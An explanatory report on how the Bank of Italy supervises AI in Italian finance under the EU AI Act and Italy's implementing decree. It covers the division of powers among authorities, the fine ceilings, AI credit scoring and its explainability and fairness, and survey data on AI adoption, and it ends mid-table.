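# The Bank of Italy and the Supervision of AI in Italian Finance

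## The Bank of Italy's powers under Italy's AI law

The Bank of Italy is Italy's central bank and one of its financial supervisors. It belongs to the Eurosystem, which runs monetary policy for the euro area, and it checks that banks and other financial firms hold enough capital, control their risks and deal fairly with customers. Since 2014 it has shared the supervision of banks with the European Central Bank (ECB). The ECB directly supervises the "significant" banks, generally those with more than 30 billion euros in assets, through teams that include Bank of Italy staff. The largest Italian ones are Intesa Sanpaolo and UniCredit. The Bank of Italy directly supervises the "less significant" banks, payment firms and non-bank lenders.

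A newer task comes from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets common EU rules for AI systems and grades them by risk. The Act bans a few practices and requires disclosure for others (people who write to a chatbot must know that they are dealing with a machine). The strictest controls fall on "high-risk" systems, which are defined mostly by their use. Annex III lists these uses, and two matter to almost any bank: assessing a person's creditworthiness, in point 5(b), and choosing among job applicants, in point 4. A small neural network that ranks loan applicants is therefore high-risk, while a much larger one that forecasts how much cash a bank's cash machines will need is not.

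Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. A bank that buys a scoring system from a software company is therefore a deployer, while a bank that builds its own has the duties of both provider and deployer.

Every EU country must name market surveillance authorities, a term from product-safety law, to enforce the AI Act. These authorities check whether AI systems meet the Act's requirements and are safe for the people they affect, and they can order corrections and impose fines. This differs somewhat from the usual work of a bank supervisor, which is mainly to check whether banks are sound.

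### How the Bank got the role

Under Article 74(6) of the EU AI Act, when a regulated financial firm supplies, puts into service or uses a high-risk AI system, the default market surveillance authority is the national body that already supervises the firm under EU financial law. This rule applies only to the extent that the system is directly connected with the financial service. Article 74(7) lets a country choose a different authority, provided that it ensures coordination, so Italy could have given all of this supervision to its cybersecurity agency.

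Parliament passed Italy's general AI law, Law 132/2025 (*Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), in September 2025. Article 20 names two national AI authorities. ACN, the cybersecurity agency, is the general market surveillance authority, and AgID, the digital agency, oversees the bodies that certify AI systems. The same article preserves the market surveillance role that Article 74(6) of the EU AI Act gives to the three financial supervisors: the Bank of Italy, CONSOB for securities markets and IVASS for insurance.

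The law delegated the task of defining the supervisors' powers to the government. The cabinet gave a draft decree preliminary approval on 10 June 2026. On 3 July the minister for relations with Parliament sent it to the Senate and asked for an urgent examination, although the opinions of ACN, AgID and the data protection authority had not yet arrived. Italpress' *Ok del Cdm al decreto legislativo sull'IA* (2026) reported the cabinet's final approval on 4 August. The draft became Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026. Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act* (2026) records that the decree appeared in the official gazette on 8 October and took effect on 23 October.

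The final decree has 54 articles, according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale che cosa cambia con le nuove regole targate Ue* (2026), up from 51 in the June draft. The Bank's role is still set out in Articles 5(b) and 17, according to Studio Cataldi. The rules on complaints and fines were in Articles 18 to 25 of the draft, and the final decree may number them differently or change the amounts of the fines.

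### Which authority for which system

Article 5 of the draft decree, *Schema di decreto legislativo* (2026), assigns responsibility for high-risk AI systems in finance by the law that governs the service rather than by type of firm. The Bank of Italy is responsible for systems used in lending and other services under the Consolidated Banking Act of 1993. CONSOB is responsible for those used in services under the Consolidated Law on Finance of 1998, and IVASS for those used in insurance and its distribution under the insurance code of 2005. An AI system that prices life insurance therefore falls to IVASS even when a bank sells the policy.

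In practice, the division of powers among the Bank of Italy, IVASS and CONSOB is more uneven than it looks. The government's explanatory report, included in the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), maps the division onto the current Annex III of the EU AI Act. It assigns point 5(b), on creditworthiness, to the Bank of Italy and point 5(c), on risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, to IVASS. It assigns nothing to CONSOB because the annex lists no use specific to securities markets, so CONSOB's power will apply only if the EU extends the list. For now, the Bank of Italy's broadly worded mandate over "other financial services" likewise covers only systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

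The range of firms is wide, though. The AI Act does not define the regulated financial firms it refers to, so the drafters wrote their own list. It includes Italian banks, Italian branches of banks from other EU countries, non-bank lenders, payment and electronic-money firms, and the post office's banking business, as well as the investment firms and insurers that mainly concern the other two supervisors.

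A bank might use one AI system to score loan applicants and another to sort job applicants' CVs. Both are high-risk under Annex III. The Bank of Italy supervises the scoring system because it has a direct connection with lending. The recruitment system has no such connection, since any company hires people, so ACN supervises it. Article 9 of the draft requires ACN and the financial supervisors to cooperate in such cases, through formal agreements if necessary, and allows ACN to call on the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police. The same article covers a bank's systems that are not high-risk, so ACN also supervises a customer-service chatbot, which has a transparency duty.

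Authority is harder to assign when a bank buys a scoring system from a software company. Article 17 gives the financial supervisors their powers over the financial firms they supervise, and the software company is usually not one of those firms. On this wording, ACN appears to be the authority for the company as provider and the Bank of Italy the authority for the bank as deployer, even though both are dealing with the same scoring system.

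The AI Act gives the ECB, which supervises significant banks, no enforcement role. The ECB's supervisory tasks are prudential, concerning the safety and soundness of banks, and do not include market surveillance. The draft's list of financial firms also makes no distinction between significant and less significant banks. The Bank of Italy is therefore the authority for a loan-scoring system at Intesa Sanpaolo or UniCredit, just as it is at a small cooperative bank. Consumer protection likewise stayed with national authorities when the ECB took over supervision of the large banks.

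Under Article 74(7) of the AI Act, the Bank of Italy must report to the ECB without delay anything from its market surveillance of banks that may interest the ECB as prudential supervisor. For example, its inspectors might find that a large bank's scoring model badly underestimates defaults among young borrowers. Under the AI Act, that raises questions about the model's accuracy and the treatment of applicants. It also concerns the ECB, because it is a sign that the bank's loans may be riskier than its accounts suggest. The ECB can then use its own prudential powers, while the Bank of Italy keeps the AI Act case.

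### What the Bank can do

Most of the Bank's powers under the decree come from EU law. According to a commentary for Diritto Bancario (2026), the decree aims to fit national law to the European framework without creating a separate Italian regime. Article 17 of the decree, for example, gives the financial supervisors the powers in the AI Act and those in Articles 14 and 16 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. Under Articles 14 and 16, the Bank can demand documents and technical data, inspect premises without warning, open an investigation on its own initiative, and order a firm to correct a system or withdraw it. The AI Act adds access to training data and, under stricter conditions, to source code.

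The Bank may also check how a financial firm conducts tests in real conditions, in which a provider tries out a high-risk system on actual people before it goes on the market. These tests can take place outside the official testing schemes. The Bank may inspect them remotely or on site, again without notice if it chooses.

The Bank can also write rules. Article 17 of the draft lets the financial supervisors issue implementing provisions, including provisions on how they will exercise their powers, and Article 11 lets them publish guidelines, recommendations and good practices. The Bank has more freedom here than ACN, which can propose the rules for its own inspections but needs the prime minister to adopt them by decree. The Bank's provisions must still stay within the AI Act and cannot add uses to the high-risk list.

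People who think a firm has broken the AI Act can complain to the competent authority under Article 85 of the Act. For a loan-scoring system, that authority is the Bank of Italy. Article 18 of the draft is slightly puzzling because it requires each authority to handle complaints in its own way, but also requires ACN's director general to set the procedure by decree.

Article 18 also extends the work of the Arbitro Bancario Finanziario, the banking ombudsman, to breaches of the AI Act by firms that belong to the scheme, provided the breach occurs in an activity the ombudsman already covers. The ombudsman settles disputes between customers and financial firms out of court. Its decisions do not bind a firm as a judgment would, but the scheme makes it public when a firm fails to comply. This route may be more useful to a rejected applicant than a complaint to the Bank, which may lead to an inspection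 or a fine, because the ombudsman deals with the customer's own dispute.

### The fines

For minor breaches, the draft let the authority use a milder measure than a fine. It could order the firm to stop and put things right or, if the breach was already over, publish a statement naming the firm and describing what it had done. A firm that ignored an order faced the ordinary fine increased by up to a third, within the usual ceiling.

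Article 23 of the draft set each of those ceilings at a fixed sum or a share of the firm's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. A hypothetical bank with a turnover of 2 billion euros would face the following ceilings.

| Breach | Ceiling in the draft | Ceiling for the hypothetical bank | Competent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned AI practice | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | ACN |
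| Provider's duties on a high-risk system | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | Bank of Italy for loan scoring, ACN for recruitment |
| Deployer's duties on a high-risk system | €1 million or 0.5% | €10 million | Bank of Italy for loan scoring, ACN for recruitment |
| Openness, for example about chatbots | €5 million or 1.5% | €30 million | ACN |
| Wrong or misleading answers to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | The authority that asked |

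The percentage gives a higher maximum fine than the fixed sum once turnover passes 500 million euros for a provider or 200 million for a deployer, so it sets the maximum for all but small banks. In setting the actual fine, the authority has to weigh the criteria in Article 99 of the AI Act, such as the gravity of the breach, and whether the firm broke a substantive duty or only a formal one.

The government chose the low cap on fines for deployers. Article 99 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover for deployers too, which for this bank would mean 60 million rather than 10 million. Oddly, a deployer could therefore be fined twice as much for misleading the Bank of Italy about a scoring system as for misusing the system.

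The gap also gives banks a reason to buy AI systems rather than build them. If a bank develops its own scoring system and the system breaches the provider's duties, the maximum fine is 60 million euros. Suppose the bank instead buys the same defective system from a small software company with a turnover of 40 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts rather than the higher, so the company faces a fine of at most 3% of its turnover, or 1.2 million euros. The bank can still be fined up to 10 million as a deployer, but only for its own failings in using the system. Banks also consider factors other than fines when deciding whether to build a model, and a withdrawal order could hurt more than either fine. Still, the Bank of Italy's largest penalty applies to banks that develop their systems in-house, where its inspectors have the easiest access to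 the work.

Article 24 of the draft required the Bank to follow the procedure in Article 145 of the Consolidated Banking Act, which it already uses to punish breaches of banking law. The Bank must first put the charges to the firm and must give reasons for its decision. It then publishes an extract on its website, without the firm's name if publicity would do disproportionate harm or endanger a criminal investigation. It must also tell ACN about each fine.

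### When the duties start

The Bank has its powers, but the duties it is supposed to enforce do not yet apply. Under the original AI Act, the duties for the uses in Annex III would have begun on 2 August 2026. The EU amended this timetable through the "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify its digital rules. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council approved the amendment on 29 June. It appeared as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 in the EU's official journal, the Gazzetta ufficiale dell'Unione europea (2026), on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline.

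Fabi (2026), in *AI Act dal 2 agosto 2026, obblighi in vigore e rinvii*, reported that the duties for high-risk systems would now start in 2027, while others, such as telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot, would still start in August 2026. Parliament and the Council had both backed 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III in their negotiating positions. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that a private firm already has in service when the duties start is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a scoring model before then and leaves it largely unchanged could stay exempt for years, although such models need regular rebuilding as borrowers and the economy change.

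The AI Act's bans and transparency duties already bind banks, but ACN is responsible for them. The Bank of Italy is responsible for the high-risk duties, which the EU postponed. Until late 2027 it can write guidelines, sign agreements with the other authorities and train its inspectors, but it cannot fine a bank for breaching a high-risk duty in its loan scoring. The decree does not change the Bank's ordinary powers under banking law, which it can already use against a lender whose models are unsound.

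### Too many supervisors?

An obvious objection to this arrangement is that the draft names five market surveillance authorities: ACN, the Bank of Italy, CONSOB, IVASS and the data protection authority, whose share covers fields such as law enforcement and justice. A large bank that buys a scoring system and a recruitment system could have to deal with the Bank of Italy about the first, ACN about the second, the data protection authority about personal data in both, and the ECB about the risks to its balance sheet. The AI Act uses the same wording to require risk management, good data and human oversight for both systems, but two authorities may interpret it differently, and the bank would have to satisfy both.

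The explanatory report in the Senato della Repubblica document justifies the split by the financial supervisors' specific know-how, which seems right for credit. The Bank of Italy already examines how banks lend, whereas ACN would have to learn loan scoring from scratch or ask the Bank. But if the Bank of Italy supervised all AI inside banks, it would also have to judge whether a hiring tool treats women fairly. It has no special competence in that area, and ACN would be judging the same tool at every other employer.

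So the government kept the split and added coordination. Article 7 of the draft requires the authorities to sign agreements on sharing information and responding quickly to serious incidents. Law 132/2025 sets up a coordination committee in the prime minister's office. The financial supervisors attend when it discusses matters within their competence, and the committee may give common guidance on the agreements and on each authority's guidelines.

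Much will depend on those agreements, because the committee can give guidance, but the draft's article on it does not give it the power to decide disputes. Article 8 refers conflicts between ACN and the product safety authorities to an existing procedure, in which the industry ministry calls the parties together to resolve the case. Article 9, which covers ACN and the financial supervisors, includes no such procedure. If ACN and the Bank of Italy disagree about who should deal with a defect in a scoring system that a software company sold to forty banks, they will have to resolve the matter themselves.

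## AI in decisions on credit

Credit scoring, which estimates how likely a borrower is to repay, is much older than machine learning. A traditional score usually comes from a logistic regression. The lender estimates a fixed weight for each fact about the borrower, adds up the weighted facts and converts the total into a probability of default. A machine-learning model can also learn from past loans how the facts interact. For example, frequent overdrafts might predict default among salaried workers but hardly at all among seasonal ones. The forecasts may improve, but the lender will find it harder to tell applicants why they were rejected.

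### Ten lenders in 2022

In October 2022, almost two years before the AI Act became law, the Bank of Italy published a detailed study of AI in credit scoring, *Intelligenza artificiale nel credit scoring* (Bonaccorsi di Patti, Calabresi et al., 2022). It examined ten banks and other lenders of different sizes. The researchers chose firms that seemed to be trying out, developing or using machine learning in lending, so the results cannot show how common it was. The firms answered a questionnaire about their data, methods and controls and then met the researchers individually. The findings therefore rest largely on the lenders' own accounts.

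The ten firms had developed 38 models, of which 61% were already in use. Lenders used or planned to use 58% of the models to decide on new loans and 26% to monitor existing ones. The rest were for tasks such as pricing and debt recovery. Two-thirds of the models dealt with companies. Half of the models for new loans dealt with retail customers, but only five of these were in use, so the study provides little evidence about lending to individuals.

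About 90% of the models combined many decision trees, each of which sorts borrowers by a series of yes-or-no questions. Only two lenders had built neural networks. The data were mostly conventional, such as financial indicators, and half of the lenders also used current-account transactions. Two lenders had experimented with data from the web or social media. One seemed unlikely to continue, and the other was analysing online reviews of businesses, but the accuracy had been poor so far.

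In nearly every case an analyst made the final decision. One lender brought in a person only if the customer objected, and another was building a fully automatic process for very small loans. Some of the others planned to reduce the human role over time, such as by letting the model approve applications but not refuse them.

For 92% of the models, the lenders used techniques that explain a model's output after training, and they showed the results to developers, users and managers. No lender listed customers among the recipients. Customers who asked about the logic of a decision, as EU privacy law allows, generally received little information. The lenders justified this by saying that an analyst made the decision and used the model's output only as advice.

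They gave the same reason for doing little about discrimination. Just under half of the models had or were going to have a definition of fairness, and it was always "fairness through unawareness", which means leaving out sensitive facts such as sex. This is a weak safeguard, because a model with data on part-time work and career breaks can partly reconstruct an applicant's sex. Only one lender regularly checked a model's fairness, and none of the models for granting or monitoring loans had a safeguard against historical bias in the data.

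Some lenders also pointed out that they had built no discriminatory assumption into their models, but a model can still learn a discriminatory pattern from its training data. Bonaccorsi di Patti and colleagues cite Albareto and Mistrulli, who found that Italian banks charged immigrant-owned micro-firms about 0.7 percentage points more interest than Italian-owned ones between 2004 and 2008. More expensive loans are harder to repay, so a model trained on them could treat the effects of past pricing as evidence that immigrants are riskier borrowers.

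The lenders' regular validation reports had a similar gap. They covered accuracy for 97% of the models and stability over time for 74%, but the quality of the input data for only a little over half. Outside staff helped to develop 47% of the models and built another 8% entirely. In one arrangement, which the researchers call "double outsourcing", a supplier sold lenders the scores from a model that it had developed with another company. A lender that buys such a score may have trouble checking it and even more trouble explaining it.

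### How much accuracy machine learning adds

The lenders said they adopted machine learning mainly for its accuracy. They reported clear improvements over older methods, but their figures cannot be compared because they used different measures. The Bank's own researchers had already run a more controlled test on company loans. In *Corporate default forecasting with machine learning*, Moscatelli, Narizzano and colleagues (2019) compared how well several machine-learning models and standard statistical ones, including logistic regression, predicted which Italian companies would default.

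One property examined was discriminatory power, meaning how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers. The term does not refer to discrimination against people. The usual measure is the AUROC, which is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen company that later defaulted than to a randomly chosen company that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

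Machine learning brought substantial gains when the models used only financial indicators. The gains shrank when the researchers added data from the Bank's credit register, which records borrowers' behaviour towards the banking system, and nearly vanished when the dataset was small. Late payments and exhausted credit lines are such clear warning signs that even a simple model can use them. In a simulation of lending decisions, machine learning also moved credit towards larger and safer companies. This is good for lenders, but it fits poorly with the hope some of the ten lenders expressed that these models would widen access to credit.

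*Firms Default Prediction with Machine Learning* (Aliaj, Anagnostopoulos and Piersanti, 2020) also used the credit register and got its best results from random forests and other combinations of models. Piersanti worked at the Bank, but the study was not a Bank publication. Neither study tested consumer loans. Many small consumer borrowers fall below the credit register's reporting threshold, so machine learning might help more with consumer loans, although private credit bureaus supply some of the missing data.

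### A refused application

Suppose a woman asks her bank for 12,000 euros to buy a car. The bank's model puts her risk of default at 9%, above its limit of 6%. An analyst looks at the score for two minutes and refuses the loan. By the lenders' reasoning in 2022, the bank would owe her little explanation because a person made the decision.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in Case C-634/21 on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a bank to refuse someone a loan. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be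 a gap in protection, because the agency would have no decision to explain and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

Such decisions are still lawful if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The ruling applies most directly when a bank buys its scores from outside. In the car-loan example the bank uses its own model, so the issue is whether the analyst exercised any real judgement. If its analysts refuse almost everyone above 6%, the bank will struggle to show that they exercised any.

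A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with what an explanation must contain. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, which of her personal data the check had used and how. A complicated formula would not meet that standard, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might. If the credit agency claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the customer's interests against the agency's.

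Italy has since added rules for consumer lending through the *Decreto legislativo 31 dicembre 2025, n. 212* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2026), which brings the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive into Italian law. The directive's rules apply from 20 November 2026 and cover most consumer loans up to 100,000 euros, but not mortgages. Its Article 18 gives applicants rights whenever the credit assessment "involves" automated processing. This condition is much easier to meet than the GDPR's "solely", so the woman has these rights despite the two-minute review. She can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision, give her own view, and have a person review the refusal. When the bank rejects her, it must tell her about the automated processing.

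The directive also bars lenders from using social networks or special categories of data, such as health and religion, to assess consumers. Some of the lenders in the 2022 study had used customers' spending on medical care and charity in retail lending, and had classified it as ordinary financial data. This spending can reveal a customer's illness or religion, so a lender that still uses it is taking a legal risk. The benefit is probably small, because the models in the study gave this data little weight.

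### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply on top of these rules from late 2027. The bank's model is high-risk because point 5(b) of Annex III covers the scoring of "natural persons". The Act exempts some listed systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but it never exempts a system that profiles people, and scoring someone's finances is profiling. The bank therefore cannot avoid these duties by describing its model as an aid to the analyst.

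Fraud detection is an exception, so a bank's system for spotting forged payslips is not high-risk under point 5(b). Loans to companies also fall outside this point because a company is not a natural person. That would exclude most of the 38 models in the 2022 study. A sole trader, however, is a natural person even when borrowing for a business. Whether a plain logistic regression counts as AI is less clear. The Act defines an AI system partly by its capacity to infer how to produce its outputs, and lawyers disagree about whether a simple scorecard has that capacity.

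The bank in the example built its own model, so it is both provider and deployer. As provider, it must manage risks throughout the system's life and test the system's accuracy, robustness and security. It must document the design, the data and the test results in enough detail for an authority to check them. The system must keep logs automatically and allow a person to oversee it. For credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance, without an outside certifier, and then registers the system in an EU database.

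The provider's duties on data would change practice most. The bank must examine its training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps against them. Fairness through unawareness, which means leaving attributes such as sex out of the model, is not enough and can make these biases harder to detect. Suppose that, among applicants who would have repaid, the model rejects 10% of men and 16% of women. The bank can discover the difference only if it knows which applicants are women. It may therefore have to keep the applicant's sex for testing while leaving it out of the model.

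As the deployer, the bank must assign oversight of the system to staff who have the training and authority to overrule it. An analyst who has two minutes per case and a target for following the score would be poorly suited to this role. The bank must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system, monitor the system's performance and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

Before first using an AI system to score individuals, a lender must assess its effects on fundamental rights. The assessment describes who may be harmed and how, how people will oversee the system, and what the lender will do if things go wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The lender must notify the Bank of Italy of the results. In 2022 the Bank's researchers had to seek out ten lenders that used machine learning. This rule will require lenders to inform the Bank themselves, at least about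 new systems for scoring individuals.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. The consumer credit rules largely provide it for the car loan, so Article 86 may matter more to a sole trader who wants a business loan.

Banks already have to run elaborate systems of internal control, and the AI Act lets them reuse some of this work.

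| AI Act duty | Can the bank rely on its existing governance? |
|---|---|
| Quality management, as provider | Yes, except for risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents |
| Technical documentation and logs | Partly: the bank keeps them with the records that financial law already requires |
| Monitoring the system in use, as deployer | Yes, if it follows the financial rules on internal governance |
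| Examining data for bias | No general exemption |
| Human oversight | No general exemption |
| Fundamental rights assessment | No, but it can build on a privacy impact assessment |

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common guidance for bank supervisors in the EU, compared the AI Act with banking and payments law in November 2025. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, though it expected banks to do some work to integrate the two sets of rules. Bonaccorsi di Patti and colleagues had similarly concluded in 2022 that the general prudential rules, properly applied, should deal with much of the risk from machine learning.

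That is probably right about risks to the bank. But prudential rules exist mainly to keep banks sound, and a model can be accurate and profitable while treating some applicants unfairly. The same researchers noted that Italian rules on dealing with customers made only a few general references to non-discrimination. The table similarly shows that existing governance helps most with paperwork and monitoring, and least with the duties that protect applicants.

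### Can a bank explain such a score?

Lenders can reasonably object that nobody can fully explain a model made of hundreds of decision trees. A printout of every branch would be useless to the applicant and might reveal the model to competitors. Some applicants could also use a detailed explanation to game the score, for example by moving money between accounts just before they apply.

The Court's answer in the Dun & Bradstreet case deals with much of this, because it does not require the whole model. The techniques for a shorter explanation are also already in use. The most common one in the 2022 study, for 71% of the models, was Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a forecast among the facts behind it. It adds the facts to the calculation in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the forecast. For the car-loan applicant, the result might look like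 this:

- average applicant's risk: 4%
- frequent overdrafts: +3 points
- a new job: +1.5 points
- other loan instalments: +1 point
- a good income: −0.5 points
- her estimated risk: 9%

These numbers do not mean that her risk would have been 6% without the overdrafts, because the overdrafts may count for more in combination with a new job. To find out what it would have been, the bank has to run the model again with the overdrafts removed. If the result is 5%, the bank can tell her that she would have been under the limit without them. This is close to what the Court suggested, and it costs the bank very little.

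The explanation is still partial. Several changes might have brought her under the limit, and the bank chooses which one to mention. It could mention overdrafts and omit medical spending. One applicant's explanation also cannot show whether the model treats women worse than men, because that requires tests on many borrowers. Cascarino, Moscatelli and Parlapiano (2022) examined how to interpret machine-learning forecasts of default in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Bank of Italy. Better tools for interpretation would not settle which facts a lender ought to disclose.

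A lender could also use a simpler model. None of the ten lenders in 2022 had used techniques designed to make a model understandable from the start. Moscatelli and colleagues' results suggest that a simpler model might be only slightly less accurate where a lender has good data on past repayment, although someone would have to test this on consumers. The claim that explanation is impracticable is therefore a reason not to publish an entire model, which the law does not require, but a much weaker reason for telling the applicant almost nothing.

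### What the Bank expects of lenders

The GDPR, the consumer credit rules and the AI Act are binding, although the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EBA's 2020 guidelines on granting loans have less legal force, but supervisors expect banks to follow them. Under the guidelines, banks that use automated models should already understand the models' limits, prevent bias, keep results traceable and let staff override them. The Bank of Italy applies these guidelines in its supervision, and they are the nearest thing it has to detailed expectations about AI in lending.

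The Bank of Italy's staff papers are not binding. The 2022 study reflects only its authors' views, even though several of them worked in supervision. Giuseppe Siani, the head of the Bank's banking and financial supervision department, spoke on credit, innovation and supervision at an October 2026 workshop about AI and European regulation in lending (Bank of Italy, *Intervento di Giuseppe Siani al workshop "Credito 2026"*, 2026). Such a speech can influence lenders, but it cannot create a legal duty or support a fine.

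The Bank appears to have issued no binding rule specifically on AI in credit. Its July 2026 message to firms on advanced AI was about the security of their computer systems. Any rule under the AI decree would spell out duties that are still a year away.

The Bank need not wait that long to act for someone like the car-loan applicant. The new consumer credit rules are part of the banking law it already enforces, and they apply to automated assessments whether or not the model counts as AI. If a lender refuses to explain its score or to have a person review it, the Bank can treat the refusal as a breach of consumer credit law. The data protection authority enforces the GDPR rights that the Court interpreted in the two scoring cases.

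## How Italian financial firms use AI, and what the Bank tells them

The 2022 study of ten lenders could not show how many Italian firms use AI, or what they use it for outside lending. The Bank relies on questionnaires for that information. These reach hundreds of firms, but the answers are self-reported.

### The Bank's own surveys

In its regular Fintech Survey, the Bank asks the firms it supervises about their spending on financial technology. In the 2025 edition it also asked what they used AI for, whether they used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and how they rated their own AI skills from 0 to 5. It found that 33% of firms had internal rules or bodies set up specifically for AI.

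Earlier editions of the survey showed that spending on new technology was rising but concentrated in a few large firms, and that lending and payments were changing the most. Firms were also working with more technology companies and buying more stakes in them. In a June 2024 speech, the Bank of Italy (2024) said that innovative companies had not taken a large share of the market from banks, despite early worries that they would. The latest survey confirmed that banks and these companies were moving from competition to collaboration.

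Many of these technology companies are outside the Bank's supervision. The Bank surveyed them separately in *Indagine Fintech sugli operatori italiani non vigilati* (2026), which covers Italian companies that work in finance or payments but do not belong to a supervised category. The online questionnaire ran from February to April 2025 and asked about 2024. The Bank is interested in them because supervised banks may make decisions using software from these companies.

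The Bank also ran a survey in 2025 on AI tools used to combat money laundering. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Intelligence Unit, which is part of the Bank of Italy. Older monitoring systems apply fixed rules, such as flagging every cash deposit above a certain sum, and produce many false alarms. A machine-learning model can rank the alarms so that staff check the most likely cases first, but it may rank a real case so low that nobody reads it.

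### The survey with the OECD

The most detailed results come from an EU-funded project that the OECD, an intergovernmental body that does policy research, carried out with the Bank. According to the OECD's *Strengthening the regulatory and supervisory framework and market practices*, the project included a survey that ran from March to May 2025 with the backing of the Italian financial authorities, and 450 financial institutions replied. The questions covered firms' current and planned uses of AI, their suppliers and data, how much autonomy their systems had, who was responsible for them, and what was holding back adoption.

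The resulting report, the OECD's *L'intelligenza artificiale nei mercati finanziari italiani* (2026), found that 39% of respondents used AI in their daily operations. The share was 70% among insurers, 59% among banks and 31% among firms active in financial markets, such as portfolio managers. Firms mostly used AI for fairly mundane tasks such as analysing data, writing and summarising text, looking for fraud and money laundering, and answering customers through chatbots. Most uses of general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, were still in development or testing.

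Three-quarters of the firms using AI reported better operational efficiency, and almost two-thirds reported higher productivity. Few saw gains in specialised market work such as reconciling transactions or managing settlement risk, the risk that one side of a trade fails to deliver. BNP Paribas' *Charts of the Week* describes this as broad adoption without much depth in core market functions. Portfolio managers may change that, since they reported nearly 1,000 AI uses in testing or production, second only to banks.

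Firms depend heavily on outside suppliers. Nearly 75% of respondents used other companies' cloud services for AI, and 39% used general-purpose models that a third party had deployed. Four main suppliers accounted for much of this business. If one of them has an outage or a security flaw, many firms could be affected at once, even if each chose its supplier sensibly.

Only 16% of respondents to the OECD survey had introduced governance specifically for AI, about half the share in the Bank's Fintech Survey. The two figures may be consistent, because the OECD's percentage includes firms that do not use AI and have little reason to write rules for it. If all the firms with such governance used AI, about 41% of AI users would have it. Other firms had adapted their existing controls.

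Half of the respondents named human oversight as their main safeguard, and most applications had little or no autonomy. The Bank encourages this caution. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Bankitalia* reported that on 12 November 2026 the Bank's deputy director general, Gian Luca Trequattrini, said of financial advice that technology does not replace the adviser's professional judgement or responsibility for the recommendation. He added that controls must grow along with the technology. But the credit study showed that an analyst's signature can be little more than a formality, and a questionnaire cannot show how often the person in charge overrules the machine.

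Nearly half of the respondents had no protection against cyber threats specific to AI. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a firm without AI systems doesn't need to protect them from threats such as tampering with training data. Such a firm still has to worry about attackers who use AI, which became the Bank's main concern in 2026.

### What the OECD suggested

Chiara Scotti, a deputy governor of the Bank, closed the discussion of the report in Rome on 24 April 2026. In her remarks, *From analysis to action* (2026), she called it a joint effort to understand better how Italian finance is adopting AI. The OECD's *Policy considerations* groups its suggestions into eight areas and addresses most of them to the Italian authorities. The consultancy iason lists the main ones:

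- collect better data on the use of AI
- make the rules clearer and coordinate them at EU level
- strengthen firms' AI governance and risk management
- set up secure ways to share data
- support collaboration between public bodies and companies
- build up the supervisors' own skills

Only one respondent in five named unclear regulation as an obstacle, often because they were unsure how the AI Act fits with existing financial law. The European Banking Authority compared the two sets of rules and found no significant contradictions. The case for clearer rules is therefore weaker than it may seem. Small firms still have a fair complaint, because they have to pay someone to work out how the rules fit together even when the rules are consistent.

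The more urgent suggestion is to collect better data. The survey's figures are from spring 2025, and the market has since had more than a year of much stronger models. If a supervisor needs a special project to count AI users, its figures will usually be out of date.

### What the surveys cannot show

According to BNP Paribas, the 450 firms that replied were 49% of those supervised, which implies a total of about 920. About 175 of them, or 39%, used AI. The share among all supervised firms would be 19% if none of the other 470 used AI, and 70% if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, but firms with an AI project may have been more willing to answer a questionnaire about AI, in which case 39% is too high.

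The percentage of firms that use AI is also a poor guide to how many customers those firms serve. If the largest of ten banks serves 60% of all customers and is the only one that uses AI, the adoption rate in a survey would be 10%, although most customers deal with a bank that uses it. The real figures probably have some of this distortion, since a few large firms do most of the spending on new technology in Italy.

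Self-rated skills are even harder to interpret. A bank with twenty data scientists and a small lender that has only bought a chatbot may both rate themselves a 3, the bank because it knows what it cannot do and the lender because its chatbot works. Averaging the scores within each group of firms hides this problem. The answers can help the Bank decide where to look, but it would need to inspect the systems to learn whether they work well.

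### Three channels for innovators

The Bank also learns about new technology when firms approach it through three channels, which differ mainly in how much the Bank commits to a project.

| Channel | What a firm gets | What it does not get |
|---|---|---|
| Canale Fintech | Informal contact with the Bank about an idea and the rules that may apply | An authorisation or a binding ruling |
| Milano Hub | Support from the Bank's experts for projects selected through calls for proposals | An exemption from the rules |
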